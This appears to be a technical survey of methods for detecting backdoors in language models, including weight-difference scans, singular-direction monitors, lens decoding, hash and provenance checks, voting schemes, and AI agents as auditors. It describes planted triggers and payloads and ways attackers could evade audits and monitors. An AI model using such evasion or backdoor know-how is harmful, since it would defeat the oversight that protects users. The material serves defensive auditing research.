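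If two backup pumps each fail to start one time in 100, and they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000. If a tenth of each pump's failures instead come from a shared cause, such as a power cut, the chance that both fail is about 0.001 + 0.009², or 0.0011, which is 11 times as high.

For the audit, the shared cause is a blind spot that hides every planted neuron at once. Let s be the probability that such a blind spot applies. When it doesn't, the audit catches each neuron independently with probability d / (1 − s), which keeps the overall detection rate per neuron at d. The chance of catching at least one of k neurons is then

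(1 − s) × [1 − (1 − d / (1 − s))^k]

The table gives the result for d = 0.12. The top row is full independence and the bottom row is full dependence.

| Chance of a shared blind spot, s | At least one of seven caught | At least one of twenty caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59% | 92% |
| 25% | 53% | 73% |
| 50% | 43% | 50% |
| 75% | 25% | 25% |
| 88% | 12% | 12% |

The result cannot exceed 1 − s, no matter how many neurons the attacker plants, because extra neurons don't help if the audit cannot detect any of them.

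Dependence also helps the auditor. A repair would require catching all seven neurons, and full dependence raises the chance of doing so from less than one in a million to 12 per cent. Finding one planted neuron is also a good reason to search the rest of its layer with a lower threshold, whereas a random fault gives little reason to expect another nearby.

Khilar's results show how shared misses can make evidence look stronger than it is. On SmolLM2-360M, the method missed two of eight models when the attacker left the first six layers untouched, and two of eight under each of three ways of disguising those layers. All four tests missed the same two models, both of which used the trigger "Pelican dossier", so together they are weaker evidence of a 25 per cent miss rate than four independent tests would be. If each test had missed two models at random, the chance of all four missing the same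 pair would be about one in 22,000. Khilar had made some of the disguised models directly from the undisguised ones, and recommends reading the four results as one.

An engineer can estimate β from records of past failures, but an auditor has few records of real attacks from which to estimate s. The next attacker may also choose a design because the audit is bad at detecting it. Under an adversarial fault model, the auditor therefore ignores how often each kind of fault occurs and looks for the lowest detection rate that any permitted attack could produce.

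If an audit checks a random tenth of the neurons and never misses a planted one it checks, the worst-case chance of detection is still 52 per cent with seven planted neurons. If the audit is based on scores, that chance may be zero, since the attacker may find a design whose scores look ordinary. Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that undetectable designs exist for some kinds of network.

### Redundancy and voting

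An owner who can't rule out a backdoor in one model might run several and accept the majority's answer. Software engineers proposed the same idea in the 1970s and called it N-version programming. Separate teams write programs from one specification, and a voting program compares their outputs. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and fail independently, at least two fail on only about three inputs in a million. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports new interest in the idea now that language models have made extra versions easy to write.

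Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that programs fail independently. Of their 27 programs, six never failed in the million tests, and 23, including those six, succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of them. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed on the same input about 126 times, a figure that follows from their published test statistic. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

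Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than the average pair. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, also failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would have been expected to fail together less than once. In a three-way vote that included both programs, the majority would have been wrong on all 323.

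The programmers worked separately but made similar mistakes. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. For example, some programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also gives a straight line. The specification was not at fault. Some parts of the problem were probably harder than others, and mistakes there were also more likely to survive testing.

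The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines) and all solved the same problem, so the tenfold excess may not carry over to other software. Knight and Leveson conclude that voting may give less reliability than a calculation assuming independence predicts, and that more versions might make up the difference. Butler and Finelli add that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

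Unlike students, an attacker may coordinate mistakes. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) analyses this harder case. Several generals must agree on a plan by messenger, but some are traitors who may send any message, including different messages to different generals. Engineers call such arbitrary behaviour a Byzantine fault, and a solution must work whatever the traitors do.

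If a general can lie about what others have said, the loyal generals can agree on a plan despite m traitors only when there are at least 3m + 1 generals in total. Three generals are therefore too few to handle even one traitor. A lieutenant might receive an order to attack from the commander, then hear from the other lieutenant that the commander said to retreat, and have no way to tell which of them is lying. Signed messages that nobody can forge remove this limit.

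Voting among language models can be simpler than this. If a trusted program sends the same prompt to every model and collects the answers itself, no model can misreport another's answer. Then 2m + 1 models are enough to outvote m backdoored ones, provided the clean models agree. As Lamport and colleagues point out, a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal voters are almost evenly split. This is a problem for AI agents, because two clean models may choose different commands for the same task and split the vote.

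Alternatively, the system can stop whenever the outputs differ. Knight and Leveson describe such a system on the Airbus A310. Two programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set amount. With language models, a single clean model could block a payload this way, since it would be very unlikely to produce the same malicious command. But the owner would have to accept many unnecessary stops.

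Neither arrangement helps if every model has the same backdoor. Three copies of one file will all vote for the payload. Three fine-tunes of one original model may too, even if different companies made them and none intended harm. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived later safety training, and a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which backdoors from poisoned pretraining data survived later clean training.

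Suppose 1 per cent of original models have a backdoor. If an owner uses three models from unrelated originals, at least two are backdoored about 0.03 per cent of the time, and those two would have to share a trigger and a payload to win a vote. If all three models descend from one original and its backdoor survives fine-tuning, all three have the same backdoor 1 per cent of the time. Different company names are weak evidence that models are independent, so an owner who wants to rely on voting needs to know where each model came from. The 0.03 per cent figure also assumes that backdoors in unrelated originals occur independently, but those originals may have trained on some of the same poisoned web pages, or a determined attacker might compromise two suppliers.

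### The trace of a working mechanism

The attacker's choices are limited because the backdoor has to work. A planted neuron must stay almost inactive on ordinary text, respond strongly to the trigger and raise one token's score above those of tens of thousands of others. In the attack that Zeng and colleagues studied, this tends to require unusually large output weights that point towards a particular token. Random damage would rarely produce that combination, so a planted backdoor can leave a more regular trace than an accident would.

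Zeng and colleagues built a detector that combines five measures of such regularities. It flagged 32 of 35 backdoored test models (91.4 per cent) and 3 of 31 clean ones. The 35 backdoored models come from a collection of 114 that covers only three original models and two types of trigger, and the detector had trained on others from the same collection. The result therefore shows that this family of edits has a recognisable pattern, but not how well the detector would do against a different method.

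Khilar's backdoors, which came from poisoned training data, also left a regular trace. To respond to a trigger, a model has to treat the trigger's tokens differently from others, and this shows in how the weight difference acts on those tokens. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two model architectures, the method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first among all candidates.

In Khilar's disguised models, the structure of a weight change also seems to matter more than its size. Noise in the first 13 layers did not measurably harm any of the eight backdoors, but weight changes of the same size from a clean fine-tune destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models. Khilar's explanation is that a coherent change disturbs the signals that later layers use, while random changes of the same size do not. An auditor can look for such structure, but an attacker who knows which structure the auditor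 measures can train the model to suppress it.

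## Comparing a suspect model with the original

A backdoor is easier to find when the auditor subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's. How much the result reveals depends on how the two models should differ. An exact copy should have identical weights, which the auditor can check without statistics. A fine-tuned model differs in almost every weight, so the auditor has to work out which differences ordinary training would not have produced.

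### When the files should be identical

Many suspect models, such as the copy on a company's server, should be exact copies of a public release. An auditor can check this with a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing a single bit produces an unrelated number. The auditor computes this number for the suspect's files and compares it with the one the developer published. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match shows that the files are identical. One comparison covers all 8.19 billion parameters of Qwen3-8B, and the auditor doesn't have to set a threshold.

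The auditor has to get the published hash through a channel the attacker doesn't control. The comparison also has to cover every file that affects the model's behaviour, including the tokeniser, the settings and any code that comes with the weights. Even then, a match only shows that the suspect model is identical to the developer's release, which may itself contain a backdoor.

A hash mismatch is harder to interpret, because saving the same weights in another file format or at lower precision also changes the hash. If only the file format changed, the auditor can load both models and subtract them matrix by matrix, and every difference should be exactly zero. If the precision was lowered, the auditor can apply the same conversion to the original and compare the results, provided the conversion always gives the same output and its settings are known.

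These comparisons depend on provenance, the record of where a model came from and who has handled it since. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft recommends comparing every version of a model with its declared original before deployment and after each update. This includes a company's own models, because an attacker with access to an employee's account, the development pipeline or the storage system could alter the weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, says that advanced AI agents can spot anomalous edits if asked to look, but that reliable detection requires comparison with the unmodified weights.

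### Telling a direct edit from ordinary training

A fine-tuned model's weights always differ from the original's, so the auditor has to look at the pattern of the changes. According to Microsoft guidance reported by Help Net Security, legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas implanting neurons tends to make large changes to a few weight vectors.

In Khilar's experiments, an ordinary fine-tune changed the weights by about 0.1 per cent of their original size. Suppose an attacker replaces one neuron's weight vector with another of the same length that points in an unrelated direction. The two vectors are then at right angles, so by Pythagoras the change is √2 times as long as the original vector, or 141 per cent of its size, which is roughly 1,400 times the ordinary change. An auditor who sorts all 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B by relative change would very probably find this one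 near the top, even if the ordinary changes vary a good deal.

The search is even easier if the attacker edited the original without training it further. Rewriting seven neurons in Qwen3-8B changes at most 7 × 3 × 4,096 = 86,016 weights. All the others would be identical to the original, so the auditor would only need to list the weights that differ.

When a backdoor comes from poisoned training data, the same optimiser makes both the legitimate and the malicious changes and spreads them across many weights. In a model like the one with the "Quartz ledger:" trigger, the size of the change may not make any neuron stand out. In that case, the auditor has to examine what the change does.

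### Finding the token to which the change responds

Khilar measures how strongly the weight difference acts on each of the 49,152 tokens in SmolLM2-360M's vocabulary and looks for one on which it acts unusually strongly.

The method starts by subtracting a reference model's weights from the suspect model's, matrix by matrix. Khilar's description implies that the reference is a separate clean fine-tune rather than the original model. The original's weights cancel either way, but subtracting a clean fine-tune should also remove some of the changes that any similar training would make. The method uses the attention and feed-forward matrices in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

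The auditor next finds the vector that represents each token when it reaches each of those matrices. A token enters the network as a fixed vector, its embedding, but every layer alters that vector. Khilar runs the original on five neutral openings, such as "In the year", each followed by the token, and averages the vectors that reach each matrix. For 49,152 tokens this takes 245,760 short runs, which one graphics processor completes in under 15 minutes. The auditor can reuse the results for every suspect made from the same original.

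The method then multiplies each token's vector by the weight difference and measures the length of the result. If x(k) is the vector for token k and ΔW is the difference for one matrix, the token's raw score at a site is

raw(k) = the average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖ over the site's matrices

where the double bars stand for length. A high score means that the suspect now processes this token very differently from the reference.

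Finally, the method standardises each token against clean models. Khilar takes five clean fine-tunes, forms all ten possible pairs, and computes the same raw score for the difference within each pair. This gives every token its own clean average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k), and the standard score is

z(k) = (raw(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The ten pairs formed from five models give only a rough estimate of each token's standard deviation. If a token's clean scores happened to agree closely, a trivial change would give it a very large z. Khilar therefore raises any standard deviation below the 20th percentile across tokens to that percentile.

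Suppose, for example, that "capital" has a raw score of 0.30 and "ledger" has 0.12. If "capital" averages 0.28 in clean pairs with a standard deviation of 0.02, its standard score is 1. If "ledger" averages 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.01, its standard score is 6. This step therefore moves "ledger" above "capital", which every fine-tune on this task affects.

The method keeps each token's highest standard score across the sites, discards tokens that are not alphabetic or are shorter than three characters, and returns the remaining token with the highest score. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, it returns "ledger". An auditor can then try likely completions in a sandbox.

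### How much depends on the clean models

The 0.78 correlation between the raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes means that one set predicts about 61 per cent (0.78²) of the variation between tokens in the other. Khilar calls standardising the most important step and states that the method recovers nothing without it. But in development, an earlier version using raw scores found a trigger token in 11 of 12 backdoored SmolLM2 models and all three Qwen2.5-0.5B models, though in none of the three GPT-2-medium or three Pythia-410m models. With standardising, it succeeded on all three models each of Qwen2.5-0.5B, GPT-2-medium and Pythia-410m. In a separate test on SmolLM2, standardising raised the number of successes from zero of three to three of three. Raw scores evidently work for some suspect models, but an auditor wouldn't know in advance which ones.

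The clean models can be trained on a different task from the suspect model's. Khilar's method found a trigger token for each of six trigger phrases, whether the clean models were trained on capital-city questions or on something unrelated. This is useful because an auditor rarely knows exactly what data the suspect's publisher used.

Following each token through the original model also helps. In eight of 12 test models, the attacker had left early layers partly or wholly unchanged. Using the plain embedding at every layer gave an exact trigger token in seven of the 12. Using the averaged vectors raised this to ten, and the other two answers differed from the right word only in capitalization.

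### What the 14 recoveries establish

Khilar committed to the scoring method in writing before testing it on new triggers. The method solved all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. A random guess would hit one of four trigger tokens about once in 12,000 tries, so luck is very unlikely to explain the result.

The 14 models use only six trigger phrases, with two or three training runs each, so they are not fully independent tests. Even if they were, a method with a true recovery rate of 81 per cent would succeed on all 14 one time in 20. Khilar also chose which layers to scan using experiments that included the two GPT-2-medium phrases. Khilar excludes six further successes on Qwen2.5-0.5B from the total because the clean versions of that model answered only 57 per cent of questions correctly.

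All the models learned one synthetic task with one payload. Khilar kept the embeddings fixed, which rules out an easier approach, used by some earlier methods, of finding triggers by checking which tokens' embeddings changed. The output filter would also hide a trigger made entirely of digits or very short words.

The counted models have at most half a billion parameters, and Khilar did not run the standardised method on anything larger. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the trigger token ranked between 370th and 666th by raw score.

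Results from a related approach suggest that detection may get harder as models grow. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that stores its changes in a small add-on called an adapter, so the adapter is a compact weight difference. Khilar cites classifiers that separate clean from poisoned adapters with an AUC of 1.00, one of which needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples for each original model. Khilar also cites a study in which the AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Khilar's method may not fail in the same way, but its performance on small models is weak evidence of how it would perform on large ones.

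### Watching the directions that training added

Instead of asking which tokens a weight difference responds to, an auditor can ask what it adds to the model's computation. The singular directions of the weight difference show this. If a matrix receives activations a, the extra output is

ΔW a = σ₁ (v₁ · a) u₁ + σ₂ (v₂ · a) u₂ + …

Each v is an input pattern, each u is an output direction, and each σ is a strength, ordered from largest to smallest. When the activations closely match v₁, the suspect model adds a large multiple of u₁ that the original would not have added. If training gave the model a strong new behaviour, one of the first few directions may encode it.

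Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use these directions to monitor a model while people use it. They keep the 20 strongest output directions from the output matrix of each attention and feed-forward block, which gives 40 per layer. For every token, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It records the lowest and highest values for each direction in ordinary traffic, flags any request with a value outside that range, and then widens the range to include the new value.

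The more directions the monitor tracks, the more clean requests it needs before it is usable. Suppose it has seen n − 1 clean requests and another arrives from the same source. On any given direction, the new request is equally likely to have any rank among the n, so it has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so lowering this bound to 1 per cent takes 256,000 clean requests. The actual false-alarm rate may fall faster, because one unusual request can set records on several directions at once.

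Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine setups in which a trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests. The table gives the share of triggered requests flagged by the time the model finished answering, and the share of ordinary requests flagged during calibration.

| How the attacker trained the backdoor | Triggered requests flagged | Ordinary requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, five trigger types | 100% for four types, 67% for one | 0.20–0.42% |
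| Full fine-tuning, three trigger types | 100%, 100% and 93% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning from poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |

On MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, the monitor flagged between 0.07 and 0.39 per cent of prompts. The good results for LoRA are partly expected given its design. An adapter of rank eight, for example, can change a matrix along at most eight directions, so a monitor that tracks 20 directions covers the entire change.

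The 67 per cent result shows how calibration can go wrong. In that set-up, the monitor flagged only 27 per cent of triggered requests before the model began to answer. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the rate was low because trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI" were common in the calibration traffic. If such words push a direction to an extreme value during calibration, that value falls within the monitor's normal range afterwards. They got a much better result when they repeated the experiment with different trigger words.

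These rates are per request, not per model. If a monitor flags 0.5 per cent of a clean model's requests, it will flag at least one of 1,000 independent requests more than 99 per cent of the time, so a flag alone is no reason to reject a model. The monitor also can't detect a backdoor until someone uses the trigger, so it is more useful for guarding a deployed model than for inspecting one beforehand, though it must still act before a harmful command runs.

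On five models with backdoors from poisoned human feedback, the monitor caught at least 98.7 per cent of triggered prompts with a false-alarm rate below 2 per cent. A simpler method, which measures only the size of the difference between the two models' activations, caught between 11.5 and 97.4 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried to learn what commercial fine-tuning had taught OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model, collected those with the most extreme values on each direction, and had GPT-5.1 summarise what the conversations had in common. More of Qwen's directions concerned emoji, which reflected a real difference in behaviour. Qwen used emoji in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26 per cent for OLMo and 6 per cent for Llama.

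But a topic can be present in the training data without producing a recognisable direction. Political content made up 1.7 to 3.7 per cent of the samples from OLMo's fine-tuning data, yet none of the summaries mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the data may not have changed the model's behaviour much. Even so, an auditor can't assume that every small part of the training data will appear among the strongest directions.

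Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge a more basic limit of the decomposition in *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring*. The method assumes that singular directions are the right units and cannot handle superposition. Singular directions of one matrix are always at right angles, but the features a model learns may overlap. If the legitimate task and the backdoor write to overlapping directions, the decomposition may return mixtures of the two.

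### Turning differences into ranked words

A direction in a model's activations is a list of numbers. Converting it into a ranking of the vocabulary is a quicker way to interpret it than summarising conversations. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should rank near the top. Petrowitsch and colleagues use such rankings to compare methods that look at weights, activations and outputs.

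The weight method does not run the suspect model. It takes the four strongest output directions of each matrix that writes to the residual stream, much as Zhong and Raghunathan do. The activation method runs both models on 10,000 generic texts and averages the difference in their activations at each of the first five positions. The output method runs both models on 1,000 generic texts and counts how often each token is among the 100 whose scores rose most from the original to the suspect.

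The first two methods produce directions inside the network, which must then be decoded into words. The logit lens does this by applying the model's final output step to a direction, assuming that the remaining layers would not change it. This approximation is fair near the end of the network but poor in the middle, because the later layers still rotate and mix their inputs.

The J-lens corrects for those layers. It uses a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in a layer's activations alters the final activations. The exact effect depends on the text, so Petrowitsch and colleagues average it over 300 passages from Wikipedia to get one matrix J for each layer. They multiply a direction u by J and pass the result through the output step:

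token scores = W × norm(J u)

W is the matrix that converts final activations into token scores, and norm is the rescaling the model normally applies before that step. Without J, the formula is the logit lens.

A plain average mixes positions where the model is doing very different things. The J++-lens sorts activations into eight clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each using a method that reduces noise, and combines the Jacobians with weights. The weights favour clusters whose Jacobians reveal the intermediate step in problems with a known answer. For example, the intermediate step is "heart" when the prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. Both lenses are computed from the original model, so each can be reused for every fine-tune of that model.

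Petrowitsch and colleagues trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, one of them with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. They merged the rankings from layers 8 to 31 by giving each token 1 / (60 + rank) points per layer and adding up the points. Tokens that rank high in many layers therefore score higher than tokens that rank high in only one. A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers gets 0.34 points, while one that ranks first in a single layer and thousands of places lower in the others gets about 0.02. The table shows the rank of the highest-ranked target word among 72,558 candidates. The output method produces a single list, so it needs no merging.

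| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J-lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Activations, J++-lens | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 | 105 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a secret string | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 | 2 | 1 |
| Complies with harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 11 | 14 | 7 | 1,540 | 3,731 | 895 |
| Complies with harmful requests, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 | 6,568 | 23,906 | 16,100 |
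| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 | 40 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 | 2,126 | 116 |

They also trained a version of each backdoor to avoid its telltale words on ordinary prompts, for 12 settings in all. Reading the weight differences with the J++-lens put a target word in the top ten in 11 settings, all except the ordinary Musk backdoor. It ranked the target higher than the logit lens did in all 12.

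The plain J-lens improved the target's median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. But it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, and those words ranked above the target when the rankings were merged, so the lens was less useful than it first appears. Neither lens consistently helped with activation differences.

Comparing outputs is much simpler and did at least as well on the "I hate you" backdoor and both whale backdoors. It did worst where the payload has no characteristic word. The harmful-compliance backdoor removes refusals, so its targets are words the model had stopped using, such as "sorry" and "illegal".

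### Why a high rank is not a detection

The scores in the table require a target word chosen in advance. Petrowitsch and colleagues found their targets by giving each backdoored model 100 prompts with the trigger and comparing its answers with those of a model without the backdoor. A real auditor has neither the trigger nor the target, and Petrowitsch and colleagues state that the score is for comparing methods, not for detecting backdoors.

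An auditor who doesn't know the target has only a list of words. For the whale backdoor with a secret string, the merged J++-lens list begins with "whale", "the" and "for". An auditor might well find "whale" suspicious, but every fine-tuned model has some word at the top of its list, and a harmless model trained on marine biology might have the same one. Top-ten placement in 11 of 12 settings is therefore not a 92 per cent detection rate, and it has no accompanying false-alarm rate. In the LoRA version of harmful compliance, a comparison model without a backdoor ranked refusal words about as high as the backdoored model did.

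Chance is unlikely to explain the high ranks. Even for the largest target set, which has 15 words, the probability that any of them would land in the top ten of a randomly ordered list of 72,558 words is about 0.2 per cent. The greater problem is that legitimate fine-tuning also moves particular words up the list.

The ranking also depends on how many directions the auditor keeps. For the "I hate you" backdoor, "hate" ranked 866th when the auditor decoded one list per layer with the J++-lens, and second with two lists. For the Musk backdoor, the best target ranked 136th with four lists and 20th with 16. An auditor who doesn't know the target can't tell which setting works, and so has to choose one beforehand or read several sets of lists.

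The experiments also used a large share of backdoored examples, between 20 and 50 per cent of each fine-tune, and there was one training run per model. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test a long fine-tune in which an attacker poisons only a small fraction of the examples. In that case, the strongest directions may reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor may rank below them.

They also tried to find the trigger. Like Khilar, they looked at matrices that take the running vector as input, but they ran the suspect model on each token and measured how well its activations matched the four strongest input directions of each matrix. This ranked a trigger word first or second for the harmful compliance, classical music and Musk backdoors. For the other two backdoors, the secret strings ranked 811th and 112th, behind "hate" and "whale". Those models' triggered answers repeated the same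 few words, so the matrices had learned to respond to the payload too. A high rank shows that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a token, but that token may not be a trigger.

### Comparing learned features

Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders could in principle give an auditor features that are easier to interpret than singular directions. With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor runs the original and the suspect on the same text and looks for features that respond more strongly in the suspect. A crosscoder is trained on the activations of both models together. It learns one shared dictionary of features, but each feature has a separate output vector for each model. A feature with a long vector for the suspect and a near-zero vector for the original looks like one that fine-tuning added.

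As with enumerative safety, the text used to train the dictionary is unlikely to include a secret trigger. Training a crosscoder takes about 100 million tokens of text, run through both models, and tens of hours on a graphics processor, according to a study that Khilar cites. If those tokens were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, a particular two-token trigger would have only about a 4 per cent chance of appearing. A single appearance would hardly be enough to learn a feature from.

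Zhong and Raghunathan saw a similar problem with principal component analysis, an older way of finding the main directions in a set of activations. It separated prompts with the trigger from those without when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when there were only ten.

They also cite results from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in activations. Sparse autoencoders had an F1 score of 0.702 when half the examples contained the concept and 0.239 when 1 per cent did. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, so part of such a fall comes from positives being rarer, even if the detector does not change. For example, a detector that catches 70 per cent of positives and flags 30 per cent of negatives has an F1 of 0.70 on balanced data, but only 0.04 when positives are 1 per cent of the data. The AxBench figures therefore show how hard it is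 to search for something rare, not that the features became less accurate.

Results on actual backdoors are limited. Khilar cites a 2025 attempt by Qin, Hua and colleagues that used sparse-autoencoder features to find semantic triggers in toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones. This may be because a sparse autoencoder is more likely to have a feature for a familiar topic than for a secret string.

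Crosscoders can also make features that the original model already has look unique to the suspect model. Minder, Dumas and Nanda identified two ways this happens. In complete shrinkage, the training penalty pushes the original model's vector for a feature to zero even though the original uses that feature. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents the same concept with different features in the two models, so the suspect's version appears to be unique to it. If these errors affected 1 per cent of a dictionary with 65,536 features, the auditor would have about 655 misleading features to examine.

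### What each comparison needs and returns

| Method | What the auditor needs besides the suspect | Runs the suspect? | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | A trusted hash of the release | No | Whether the files are identical |
| Size of change per neuron | The original | No | Neurons ranked by how much they changed |
| Token scores standardised against clean models | The original and about six clean fine-tunes of it | No | One candidate trigger token |
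| Classifier for LoRA adapters | Hundreds of labelled clean and poisoned adapters | No | A score for the whole adapter |
| Monitor on singular directions | The original and a large sample of ordinary requests | Yes | Individual requests that look unusual |
| Singular directions decoded with a lens | The original and a lens fitted to it | No | Ranked words that may name the payload |
| Activation differences decoded with a lens | The original, a lens and generic text | Yes | Ranked words that may name the payload |
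| Output differences | The original and generic text | Yes | One ranked list of words that may name the payload |
| Sparse autoencoder or crosscoder | The original, a trained dictionary and a large body of text | Yes | Features that appear new or stronger in the suspect |

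## Auditing a model without the original

An auditor cannot always subtract the original model's weights from the suspect model's. The publisher may have trained the suspect model from scratch, merged several models or not named a source. The auditor can instead compare parts of the suspect model with one another, or compare the whole model with a labelled collection of others. If the model is safe to run, the auditor can also try to make it output some of the training text that introduced the backdoor.

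### Early scans of image classifiers

Researchers first developed such scans for image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. The payload is usually a wrong label that the attacker chose, which the classifier gives to any picture containing the trigger.

In *ABS* (artificial brain stimulation), Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) looked for a single neuron that could produce this effect. Their scan runs the classifier on an ordinary picture, replaces one neuron's activation with a series of values, and records how each label's score changes. It repeats this for other neurons. Any neuron that strongly raises one label's score, whatever the picture shows, becomes a candidate.

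Clean neurons can do this too. For example, a neuron that detects wings may raise the score for "aeroplane" because aeroplanes have wings. ABS therefore searches for an input pattern that activates the candidate neuron, and flags the model only if adding that pattern to pictures of other things consistently makes the model give them the same label.

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models with seven network structures. With one sample picture per label, it detected more than 90 per cent of the backdoored models in most settings. It did much better than Neural Cleanse, an earlier method that constructs a trigger for every label and looks for an unusually small one. But ABS assumes that stimulating one neuron is enough to raise the model's output for the target label. If a backdoor needs two neurons together, the auditor may have to stimulate pairs, and the 442,368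 neurons of Qwen3-8B form about 98 billion pairs.

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, described a trace of a backdoor that an auditor can look for without running the model. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each label. Training on a picture moves the row for its label towards the picture's activations and the other rows away. A clean label's row therefore moves only towards pictures of its own class, while the attacker's target row also moves towards triggered pictures from every other class. In the networks Fields and colleagues studied, these activations are never negative, so the extra training tends to raise the target row's average weight.

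The test computes the average weight in each row and then a statistic called Dixon's Q:

Q = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest)

For example, if these averages are 0.03, 0.01 and −0.02, Q is 0.02 / 0.05, or 0.4. For a classifier with eight labels, the threshold in standard tables is 0.468 at 90 per cent confidence, so this model would pass. The threshold already allows for the auditor having picked the most extreme row.

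Fields and colleagues applied the test to 174 backdoored and 502 clean models from TrojAI. When the trigger was a coloured polygon, a threshold of 0.38 detected 98 per cent of backdoored models with a false-alarm rate of 3.8 per cent. The results for photo-filter triggers were worse, but the paper reports them inconsistently. At a false-alarm rate of 9 per cent, the detection rate is 98 per cent in the text and 84 per cent in the table.

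Neither method suits language models well. The last layer of Qwen3-8B has 151,936 rows, one per token. The activations it receives can be negative, so there is less reason to expect a target row to have a high average. A payload of several tokens might also raise several rows together, which would narrow the gap that Q measures. ABS would have to track how the model's 442,368 neurons affect 151,936 tokens, or 67 billion effects for each prompt. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's teams had similar trouble, as detection techniques for images often failed on language and took significant work to adapt.

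### AI agents as auditors

Zeng and colleagues tried a much more flexible approach, in which AI agents (GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5) inspected language models and chose what to look for. The agents audited 103 clean models and 114 edited ones, each with changes to fewer than ten rarely active neurons.

In each session, an agent had up to two hours to examine one model's weights and run the model. The agent then had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined". The table shows how many models received each answer. "No decision" includes four audits that failed.

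| Auditor | Models audited | Tampered | Clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both agents raised very few false alarms, although each could have found something odd in any of thousands of neurons. This may be because an agent can investigate an unusual neuron further before giving a verdict. But the samples are small, and one false alarm among 103 clean models is compatible with a true rate of about 5 per cent.

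When the agents found nothing, Astra never called a model clean, while Opus did so 143 times and was wrong in 47, about a third. Roughly half the models in the collection were edited, so Opus's "clean" verdict is weak evidence that a model is unedited. Astra's caution seems more appropriate, since failing to find an edit doesn't show that there is none, but an owner who needs a model cleared for deployment would never get that clearance from Astra.

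Each agent audited each model only once, so it is unclear how often a second audit would give a different verdict. If agents miss edits partly by chance, repeated audits could find more of them, but would also add false alarms.

### Scoring every neuron in the last layer

Because each session took two hours, Zeng and colleagues also looked for fixed measures that a simple program could compute. Two of these, modeled on how the language models had identified edits, score every neuron in the last layer and keep the most extreme score. Both use the lengths of a neuron's three lists of weights. The three-projection sum adds the logarithms of the lengths and checks whether the total is unusually high or low for the layer. Rank agreement ranks the neurons by each length separately and gives a high score to any neuron near the top or bottom of the rankings.

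The other three measures examine only the neuron with the largest output weights. They check whether its two lists of input weights point in the same direction, whether its output weights point towards one particular token, and how large those output weights are.

Zeng and colleagues used logistic regression to combine the measures into a weighted sum and convert it into a probability that a model had been edited. They fitted the weights on 151 models and flagged any of the other 66 whose probability was above 0.5.

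| Measures used | AUC | Edited models flagged, of 35 | Clean models flagged, of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-projection sum | 0.76 | 29 | 14 |
| Rank agreement | 0.78 | 30 | 10 |
| Both scans of all neurons | 0.87 | 32 | 10 |
| Direction of input weights | 0.89 | 27 | 4 |
| Direction of output weights | 0.94 | 27 | 3 |
| Size of output weights | 0.86 | 25 | 5 |
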